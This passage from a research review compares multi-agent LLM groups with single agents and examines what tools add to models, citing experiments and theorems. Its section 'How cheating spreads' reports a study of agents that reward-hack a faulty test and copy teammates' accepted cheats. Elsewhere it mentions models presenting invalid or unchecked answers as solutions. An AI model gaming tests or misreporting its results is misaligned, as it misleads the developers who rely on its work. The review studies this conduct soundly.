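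However, one agent with four times the budget might not have matched the group. In this system, the harness cuts off the lead agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead saves its plan elsewhere. Sub-agents have their own contexts, which lets the group read much more in total than fits into any one context. This advantage requires very little communication.

In the version that Anthropic described, the sub-agents could not coordinate with each other, so conversation among them cannot explain the gain. The lead agent only sent each sub-agent a brief and received a report, and could not redirect the sub-agents once they had started. Anthropic also warned that groups suited most coding tasks less well than research, because coding has fewer parts that agents can work on independently.

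### A controlled comparison of five designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the independent design, several agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. In the decentralized design, agents debated in rounds. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with messages between the workers. The team tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, keeping the prompts and tools the same.

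On average, the groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied very widely. The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and the relative change for groups.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Best group with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
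| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

On financial analysis, independent agents achieved about 70% of the best group's gain without exchanging a single message. The task divides easily, since one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations. On four other benchmarks, independent agents did worse than one agent, and groups that communicated recovered much or all of the loss. Communication was clearly useful there, but largely because it fixed a problem that splitting the work had created. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the sixth benchmark, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent, while the centralized group did 19% worse.

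The independent design was also unusually weak because it had no way to choose between conflicting answers. A simple vote might have recovered some of the loss without any messages, so the table probably overstates the value of communication between agents.

A run from PlanCraft shows how a group can make an easy task harder. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only necessary job. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) had also found, from an earlier round of 180 configurations, that groups helped with tasks that can run in parallel and harmed performance on sequential ones.

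Kim and colleagues found direct evidence that agents corrected each other. When they classified the errors, single agents had failed to use information that had already been established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the benchmark or model, compared with 8.3% for centralized groups. Contradictions were also less common. But groups introduced errors of their own, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at rates of 1.8% in the centralized design and 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid.

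Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralized ones. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the transcripts, rather than the number of wrong answers. Groups failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own in the study's statistical model of performance.

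Kim and colleagues matched the systems for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but the centralized groups must have used many more tokens in total than the single agents. The two succeeded almost equally often overall (46.3% of the time for the groups and 46.6% for the single agents), yet the single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The groups presumably used the extra tokens on messages and on reading shared material, so some of their gain on financial analysis may still come from extra computation.

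Kim and colleagues also found that groups help less as the single agent gets better, and estimated that the benefit disappears once the single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Workbench is an exception in the table, with a small gain from groups even though the single agent scored 62.9%. The rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons. In a later version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they present the rule as a practical guide to choosing a design rather than a universal law.

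### Equal budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly, by giving a single agent and five kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. They tested models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that required linking several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of group, a debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best group 42.3%. Groups did better only with 100 tokens, which was too few for either kind of system to reason usefully. The single agent also tended to use less of its token allowance.

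Tran and Kiela predicted on theoretical grounds that groups would become more competitive when a single agent could not make good use of its context, and their experiment with one Qwen model supported this. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent did better than a group working in sequence, but when they replaced 70%, the group did clearly better. Removing text or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce this reversal. Groups seem to help most when misleading material needs filtering out, and less when there is just a lot of text.

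They also read the reasoning behind individual answers. In 124 cases, a single Gemini agent was right and the sequential group was wrong. In 23 of those, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer. The Leeds example illustrates this kind of loss, but messages are not the only cause. In nine of the 72 cases where only the group was right, the single agent had dropped a correct answer from its own reasoning.

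None of these agents had tools, so the results do not cover work in which sub-agents gather new information. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested agents with tools in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The group had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that made all the tool calls, and an adviser on company policy. The limit on how many tokens the group could write was based on how many a single agent used.

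The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. With the limit removed, the group at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The group did not make measurably fewer wrong changes to the database, although catching such mistakes was the main reason for having several agents. More of the group's conversations ended because it ran out of budget or did nothing.

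A flaw in the group's design caused part of this failure. The orchestrator planned the work without the tools' schemas, which only the database agent received. About three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Some of the differences may have been sensible corrections, since the orchestrator had to guess the tools' names and arguments, but the design had evidently split up information that belonged together. Yang and Shi built a repaired version but did not run the full test on it. The result also depended somewhat on which model played the customer, and with a different one the group gained ten points in one combination. Yang and Shi's findings count against this particular group more than against groups in general.

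*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts 14 ways that groups of agents fail into three classes: poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Anthropic's vague briefs are an example of poor specification, and the orders that the database agent carried out differently are an example of misalignment. A list of failures helps developers find faults, but it cannot show that groups fail more often than single agents, which also misread tasks and skip checks.

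On the present evidence, much of the gain that developers report for groups comes from extra computation. Separate contexts account for another part, especially when a task divides into independent searches. Exchanging messages contributes less, and less consistently. It helps mostly by catching errors, and this benefit has to outweigh the tokens that messages use and the details they lose. The size of each share in open-ended research is unknown because none of these studies repeats Anthropic's comparison with equal budgets. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's advice to developers to start with one agent whenever possible and add specialists only for a definite benefit.

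### How cheating spreads

Messages may still have a considerable effect on the agents that receive them when the average gain from exchange is small. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the effect of individual messages in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

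In the team experiments, agents shared a file of their teammates' code from the previous round. The harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Most of the agents ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents with an accepted cheat in their file cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

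Agents that encounter a cheat may differ in other ways from those that don't. For instance, their problem may be easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file and varied one detail at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the file contained an accepted cheat.

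Agents still cheated 44% of the time when the file contained no cheat, largely because the developer had told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told this. When agents worked in a team with an empty file and were not told this, they cheated in 4 of 68. One sentence from the developer could thus have a similar effect to an example from a teammate.

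An accepted cheat may work as permission, or it may supply a method, since no honest solution could pass the test. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that approval mattered. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they were shown, so the example had an effect even without approval. It mattered less whose work the cheat appeared to be. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

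Messages could also reduce cheating. With an unlabelled cheat in the file, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but only 18 did when an honest teammate's warning appeared in the team chat. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. In another experiment, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the file had labelled the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating despite the warning.

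Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. Every agent received the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that a message can change what an agent does, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

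The amount of context that agents shared also made a difference here. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A short written summary can leave out a bad example, just as it can leave out a useful detail such as a guest's wheelchair.

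## What can be proved about adding tools

The data processing inequality limits what one agent can learn from another's message. Other proofs show what a single model can produce with a tool that it could not produce alone. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) contains two such theorems and an experiment on mathematics problems. Both theorems are slightly wrong as stated, but they are simple to fix.

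### Answers a model could only guess

For a given prompt, a model assigns a probability to every trajectory it might write. Lin and Xu call the set of trajectories with a probability above zero the model's support. A trajectory with a chance of one in a trillion belongs to this set but will never turn up in practice, so they also define the empirical support, which has a threshold ε:

```
supp(p)   = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }
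supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

x = the prompt,  y = a trajectory,  p = the model's probabilities
```

Lin and Xu start from an earlier theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues, which holds that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards cannot add anything to a model's support and only makes existing trajectories more or less likely. Their own theorem states that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of the empirical support of a model with a tool, so the tool adds trajectories without removing any.

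To prove that it adds some, they use a random oracle, an idealised function that returns *m* random bits for each new input and repeats the same bits if the input comes up again. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 approximate one. The problem is to give the oracle's output for a certain input. A model with the oracle as a tool can call it and copy the result. A text-only model has nothing to calculate from and can only guess, so for a correct trajectory *y\**:

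```
p_text(y*) = p_tool(y*) × 2^(−m)
```

With *m* = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible outputs. Suppose the model with the tool writes a particular correct trajectory in half of its attempts. Without the tool, the same model writes it about once in 2.1 million attempts. At a threshold of one in a thousand, the trajectory is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. Each extra bit halves the text-only model's chances.

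The figure of one half is an assumption, and the proof needs one like it. Lin and Xu assume that the model calls the oracle with the right input at a reasonable rate and then uses the result. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that the model is competent with the tool, since it assumes some competence from the start. It also doesn't require the tool to be accurate. A thermometer that returned an arbitrary string would expand the model's support just as well, because the problem defines the correct answer as whatever the oracle returns.

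The argument that adding a tool removes no trajectories has a gap. Lin and Xu point out that a model with a tool can decline to use it, and so can still write anything the text-only model could. That proves inclusion for plain support, but the theorem is about empirical support, which includes only trajectories that meet a probability threshold ε. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain proof in 10% of its attempts. Given Python, it writes code half the time instead, so the proof's probability falls to 5%. If ε is 7%, the proof is no longer in the set. Using plain support doesn't fix the theorem either, because the lucky guess has a probability of 2^(−20), which is above zero, so it was already in the text-only model's support.

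The gap closes if both systems use the same network and prompt, and we count only trajectories in which every tool result is the one the tool would really return. The text that the model writes then has the same probability in both systems. The harness supplies the tool results with certainty, whereas without it the model has to guess them, so each of these trajectories is at least as likely with the tool, and inclusion holds at every ε. The excluded trajectories contain fabricated tool results, which a text-only model can write but a working harness replaces with real ones. The repaired theorem compares a model whose tool works with the same model when the tool is disconnected. It doesn't cover a comparison with a model whose prompt never mentioned a tool.

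### Loops that do not fit into prose

A text-only model can sometimes do a tool's work itself, but this uses extra tokens. Lin and Xu account for this by grouping trajectories that solve the problem with the same core algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget *B* if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most *B* tokens, counting the prompt, the output and everything that passes to and from tools.

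Their simplest example is a check on each of ten million numbers. In Python this takes a few dozen tokens:

```
for i in range(10_000_000):
    check(i)
```

In prose, a model needs a separate step for every number. At ten tokens per step, the whole check would take 100 million tokens, and the model would reach the 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiment after about 1,600 numbers.

Lin and Xu's theorem states that there is a problem size at which, for any token budget, the text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of the other model's. Read literally, this means that a single size is too large for every budget. No such size exists. A budget of 200 million tokens, for example, has room for the ten-million-step check in prose. In the proof, the size depends on the budget, so the proof supports a different statement, that for every budget there is a problem size that exceeds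 it. They probably meant this, since they write the size as *n* with a subscript *B*.

A harder problem is that Lin and Xu give examples of how long a solution in prose can be, but never prove a lower bound on its length. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time in prose would take far too long, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Under Lin and Xu's definition, the loop and the formula are different strategies, so a text-only model can solve the problem even though it can't use the loop. To show that a problem itself is out of reach, one would have to prove that it has no short solution, which is usually difficult.

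Lin and Xu's token accounting also favours tools in places. They count the solution of a system of 1,000 linear equations as a few tokens of code. But the system has a million coefficients, and if they are in the prompt, they use up the token budget with or without the tool. The tool does save tokens when the data are in a file or a program can generate them.

Lin and Xu extend both arguments informally to search engines, external memory and tools with unpredictable results. A text-only model would have to guess the contents of a search result much as it has to guess the oracle's bits.

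### Competition problems with and without Python

Lin and Xu tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on hard competition problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 therefore indicates what a model does reliably, while pass@256 is closer to empirical support.

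| Benchmark | Text only, pass@1 | With Python, pass@1 | Text only, pass@256 | With Python, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems a year, so the gaps at pass@256 amount to two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH-512 is more informative because it has 512 problems, all olympiad-level. Given 256 attempts at each, the model solved 15.4% of them (about 79) only with Python and 1.8% (about nine) only without it. The failure to solve those nine with Python may be bad luck, but a shift of probability towards code could also cause such losses.

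The two models differed in training as well as in access to Python. The one with Python had gone through reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, while the text-only one was Qwen3-8B as released. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model the same way, but left it out of the pass@k comparison. They cite earlier findings that such training raises a text-only model's pass@1 but often leaves it behind the original model at high *k*. If that holds here, training alone is unlikely to explain the gap at pass@256, though it could explain a good part of the gap at pass@1.

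Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem by how far its solution depended on standard algorithms rather than mathematical insight. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the model with Python led by about 9% at pass@256. This comparison has the same flaw as the main one, and the language model's ratings may be unreliable, but the result is some evidence that Python helped with more than calculation.

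In one transcript, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. It reduced the geometry to an equation, which took some mathematical insight. It then wrote a Python program that tested all 10,000 pairs by brute force, and gave the program's output, 940, as its answer.

In a further experiment, Lin and Xu adjusted the training to reward early use of code. The first call moved from about the 4,000th token of the response to the 1,000th, and the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

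### From five digits to a thousand

Most current language models are transformers, whose working memory grows with the length of the text. A state space model compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, so it needs less computation to process long texts. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove that this fixed-size memory limits what the model can do, and that giving it a tool can remove the limit.

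A model with a fixed memory must eventually fail at any task in which the number of likely answers grows without limit as the problems get bigger, such as addition, however long it reasons first. The simplest case can be proved by counting. If the memory has ten bits, it can be in 1,024 different states when the model starts to write its answer, so the model can give at most 1,024 different answers, but the sum of two four-digit numbers has about 18,000 possible values. A single tool call before the answer doesn't help, because the result has to pass through the same small memory.

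Repeated calls do help. Malach and colleagues give the model a tool that works like a long strip of paper divided into cells, with commands to read a cell, write in it, and move one cell left or right. They prove that for any task a computer program can carry out, there is training data from which a simple learner can acquire the procedure and apply it to problems of any length, with an error rate as low as one likes. The learner records what to do next for each combination of its current state and the symbol it has just read. In column addition, for example, each step depends only on two digits and a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations. A learner that has seen all 200 can add thousand-digit numbers because it has already seen every step they require.

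The learner in the proof matches strings, and language models are not trained that way. Malach and colleagues expect similar results for ordinary training, and their experiments support this. They trained Mamba, a state space model, to add numbers of up to five digits, and it made no errors on numbers of 1,000 digits. When they removed the tool or allowed only one call, the models barely got beyond the lengths they had trained on. The gain was smaller on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods. After training on up to eight discs, the best of ten Mamba runs solved 49% of puzzles with twelve.

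Mamba's addition is competent in the sense that it stays correct when the length changes by a factor of 200. But the model did not discover the method. Malach and colleagues wrote out long addition as a sequence of thoughts and tool calls and trained the model to reproduce it. Imitation worked here because the procedure is correct at every length.

### Facts in the weights or in a database

The random-oracle proof requires that the network's weights contain no information about the oracle. If inputs and outputs are both 20 bits long, the oracle's complete table has about 21 million bits, and a large model could memorise it. Whether the model needs a tool then depends on how much it can store.

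Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove a lower bound for facts such as a person's birthplace. If a model has *P* parameters of *b* bits each, it has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings. To be able to learn any set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each possible set, which gives:

```
P ≥ (number of people / b) × Σ log2(number of possible values of each attribute)
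```

In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). That comes to about 31 bits per person. They cite evidence that language models store about two bits per parameter in practice, so storing these facts for a million people would take roughly 16 million parameters.

The researchers prove that a transformer of at most eight layers, given a database as a tool, can answer questions about any number of people. The number of parameters it needs depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people. The model has to recognise which attribute the question concerns, copy the name into a query, and copy the result into its answer. The 31 bits per person are now in the database, where storage is cheap and someone can correct an entry without retraining the model. The lower bound describes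 the worst case, in which the facts are unrelated. When the researchers made relatives share a birthplace and an address, smaller models could memorise the data. *T1* (2025) contains a similar theorem about checking sums, which shows that a model with a suitable tool needs to retain nothing from its training examples.

The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but Houliston and colleagues note that they ignore the difficulty of training one. That difficulty appeared in their experiments, where they trained small transformers from scratch to query a database and then gave them databases of new facts. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts had largely memorised the answers despite having the tool, and on the new databases they did worse than a model that gave the same answer to every question. Models trained on more facts learned to form proper queries, which also worked on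 new facts. The tool and the format of the calls were the same throughout, so the change from mimicry to competence, by the standard used here, came from more varied training data.

### Which tools add power, and who gets the credit

Some tools extend what a model can compute in principle, and others only save effort. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a model with a fixed memory as a machine with a finite number of states. They prove that if a tool also has a finite memory, and a finite set of commands and replies, a slightly larger model could compute the same things without it. A tool with 1,000 possible states, for example, can be replaced by about ten extra bits of the model's memory. An unlimited tape, however, allows a small controller to carry out any computation. They conclude that, for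 these two kinds of tool, any gain in power depends on how many states the tool can be in and which commands and replies it allows, not on the model. They add that their results concern what is possible, not what models learn or how well they perform.

How a tool is organised can matter as much as its size. Mainen (2026) proves in *The Library Theorem* that the number of reads an agent needs grows with the logarithm of the length of its stored notes if it has an index to them, and in proportion to that length if it scans them in order. With a million pages and an index that splits a hundred ways at each level, the agent needs about three reads with the index and on the order of a million without it.

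In Zubić and colleagues' result, the added ability depends on the model as well as the tool, because a tape does nothing by itself. In the addition experiment, the tool only gave access to stored digits, and Mamba chose every step. With the random oracle, by contrast, the model only passes on a question and copies the reply. Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande (2026), in *Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles*, describe a case in between, where a tool can answer only yes or no to questions such as "is there a route shorter than 500 km?" By halving the range each time, a model can find the shortest length among a million possibilities in 20 questions. The paper proves that a transformer with a small, fixed number of layers can carry out this search. The tool does the hard work of answering each question, but the model has to work out the length from the answers.

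In all three cases, the model and tool together can do something the model can't do alone, and a theorem about their combined output applies equally to all three. Dividing the credit between model and tool requires another principle, such as an engineer's rule about which component made the decisions, or the philosophical view that a reliable tool can be part of the mind that uses it.

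## Experiments that give or withhold tools

The simplest way to measure what a tool adds is to give one model the same questions twice, once with the tool and once without. If the model answers 40 of 100 correctly alone and 55 with a calculator, access to the calculator raised its score by 15 points. Because both scores come from one model, differences in training can't explain the gap, whereas they could in Lin and Xu's comparison.

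The scores alone don't show where the 15 points came from. The calculator may have replaced the model's faulty arithmetic, or an odd result may have led the model to correct its plan. Tool access also adds tool schemas to the prompt, so it can affect answers to questions where the model never calls a tool. The net gain can also hide losses, for example if the model got 20 more questions right with the calculator but missed five it had answered correctly without it.

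Researchers also disagree about which score matters. Some think the score without tools measures a model's real ability, while others think it measures a system with a part missing. In June 2025, researchers argued about this publicly in the case of a children's puzzle.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

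Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to models that reason at length before they answer. The models had to list every move and could not run code. They solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the puzzles with eight discs and practically none with nine. Near this point the models also began to reason less, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference. The team concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

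Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimating that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate a 15-disc solution needs about 330,000 tokens, but the models had a limit of 64,000. Lawsen also found a mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Six or more pairs can never get across if the boat holds three people, but the Apple team included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

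Lawsen then asked four models to write a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They reportedly succeeded with "very high accuracy", each using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no success rates and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a firm result.

Claude Opus had written most of the comment, which Lawsen later explained was a joke and, according to The Decoder, described as full of errors. In a post quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen wrote of intending "obvious satire" and being dismayed to learn that reviewers often receive serious submissions of about the same quality. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, cited the joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* as a reason to dismiss the comment. Shin (2025) had presented it to a reading group as genuine research and had to publish a correction,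 but still thought that it raised legitimate concerns. At least one of them was certainly legitimate, and the Apple team's revised paper leaves out River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs.

Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a more careful criticism in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). Chan reran the Hanoi test and read the outputs. From nine discs upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. This would explain why the models reasoned less on larger puzzles. Chan regards skipping the work as good judgement, but a model with good judgement would presumably also have left out the wrong list.

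Limits on output length don't explain all of these failures, however. A solution for eight discs takes only about 2,500 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed at about eight discs. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. Its hardest case was five pairs with a boat that holds three people, where very few sequences of crossings work.

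### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse can come from a small, steady error rate. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it completes *m* moves without an error with probability *p*^*m*. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, note that even 99.99% accuracy per move gives only a 44% chance of a perfect 13-disc solution. DeepSeek-R1's score of 18.2% with eight discs implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. If that accuracy stayed the same at every size, its results would be as follows.

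| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

The model is no worse at making a single move in the last two rows, although they look like a collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its test, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle with shuffled disc labels, so a memorised solution would not help. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell roughly as a model of accumulating errors predicted.

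A constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before the 50th move with 12 discs but after the 100th with ten. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the sampler always picking the most likely token, and it collapsed slightly earlier. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes without it.

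The experiment without tools showed that models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of exact steps in text. Newer models have not entirely overcome this limit. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, one of which was Hanoi.

### Whether writing the program takes understanding

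In the revised Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues defend their decision to exclude tools. They wanted to assess reasoning, and consider it "crucial to separate tool use from genuine understanding". They compare the models to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. Well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the puzzle.

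They also ask how a model that can't follow a sequence of steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. The evidence is against this part of their defence, at least for short programs. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave Apple's puzzles to two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, with five attempts at each size. When the models listed the moves themselves, none solved Hanoi with nine or more discs. When they wrote Python and an interpreter ran it, all four solved it at every size up to 13 discs.

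In a third condition, the models wrote code but had to work out its output themselves. They failed again at nine discs. The prompts differed in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that the interpreter ran the code exactly, which the models could not do themselves. Chan makes a similar point about people. Chan would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves, and so would write a script instead.

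It is harder to tell whether the models understood the program or remembered it. Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginners, so a model could write the program from memory. The other puzzles are more informative. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks, and Checker Jumping requires swapping two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded with Python at the largest size, 13. Without Python, every model scored zero at this size.

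| Model | Hanoi | Blocks World | Checker Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons at length) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (reasons at length) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

On Blocks World, the models that reason at length did much better than the others, so the interpreter alone was not enough. Each model scored the same at every size from three blocks to 13, which suggests that a program worked either at all sizes or at none. This resembles competence, because a correct method works for any number of blocks.

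The Checker Jumping results point the other way. All the models failed even with three checkers on each side, where the solution has 15 moves and a simple search program would find it almost instantly. Perhaps they could write only the programs they had often encountered in training. But a fault in the prompt or the scoring could also produce zeros across all the models and puzzle sizes, and there is some reason to suspect one. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved River Crossing in four of five attempts even with seven or more pairs. But they also write that they kept Apple's boat sizes, and with those sizes such puzzles have no solution.

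A better test of understanding would alter the puzzle and ask for a new program. If the discs start scattered over all three rods, for instance, the textbook program fails, but someone who understands it can easily adapt it. Neither Lawsen nor Song and colleagues tried this.

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer come closer with a hard River Crossing puzzle, in which 20 pairs must cross in a boat that holds four. Searching every possibility was impractical, and both models tested began with a plan that did not work. GPT-4o ran its plan in Python and presented the invalid result as a solution. The reasoning model o4-mini simulated its plan in Python, found that it failed, and replaced it with one that worked. Without Python, o4-mini had sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". Khan and colleagues describe individual conversations and don't give success rates, and o4-mini may have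 recalled the second plan from memory. Still, it abandoned its first plan because of what the tool returned, so it did more than reproduce a familiar program.

Lawsen's and Song's tests don't show that a model knows when to use code, because the models were prompted to use it. Chan's replication is better evidence, because Claude offered the algorithm without being asked, in a test that gave it no way to run one.

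### More correct answers, weaker arguments

A model can reach the right answer with a tool and still reason poorly. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, collected 1,679 competition mathematics problems that a language model had classified as ones where Python was useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems. Average accuracy was 37.8% without Python and 43.3% with it.

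The comparison of reasoning covered only problems with correct final answers. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without Python, in random order, and chose the one it judged to have fewer errors. On average, it chose the solution written without Python 52.4% of the time. Solutions written with Python also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% against 46.2%), and a smaller model trained to check individual steps gave them lower marks.

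In one example, a model without Python derived the minimum of an expression step by step. With Python, the same model tried many values and reported the smallest result. The answer was correct, but trying some of the possible values doesn't prove that no other value gives a smaller result. Trying cases can be a complete argument when there are finitely many and the program checks them all, as in Lin and Xu's example with 10,000 pairs of numbers.

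The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | How often GPT-5 preferred the solution with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
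| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

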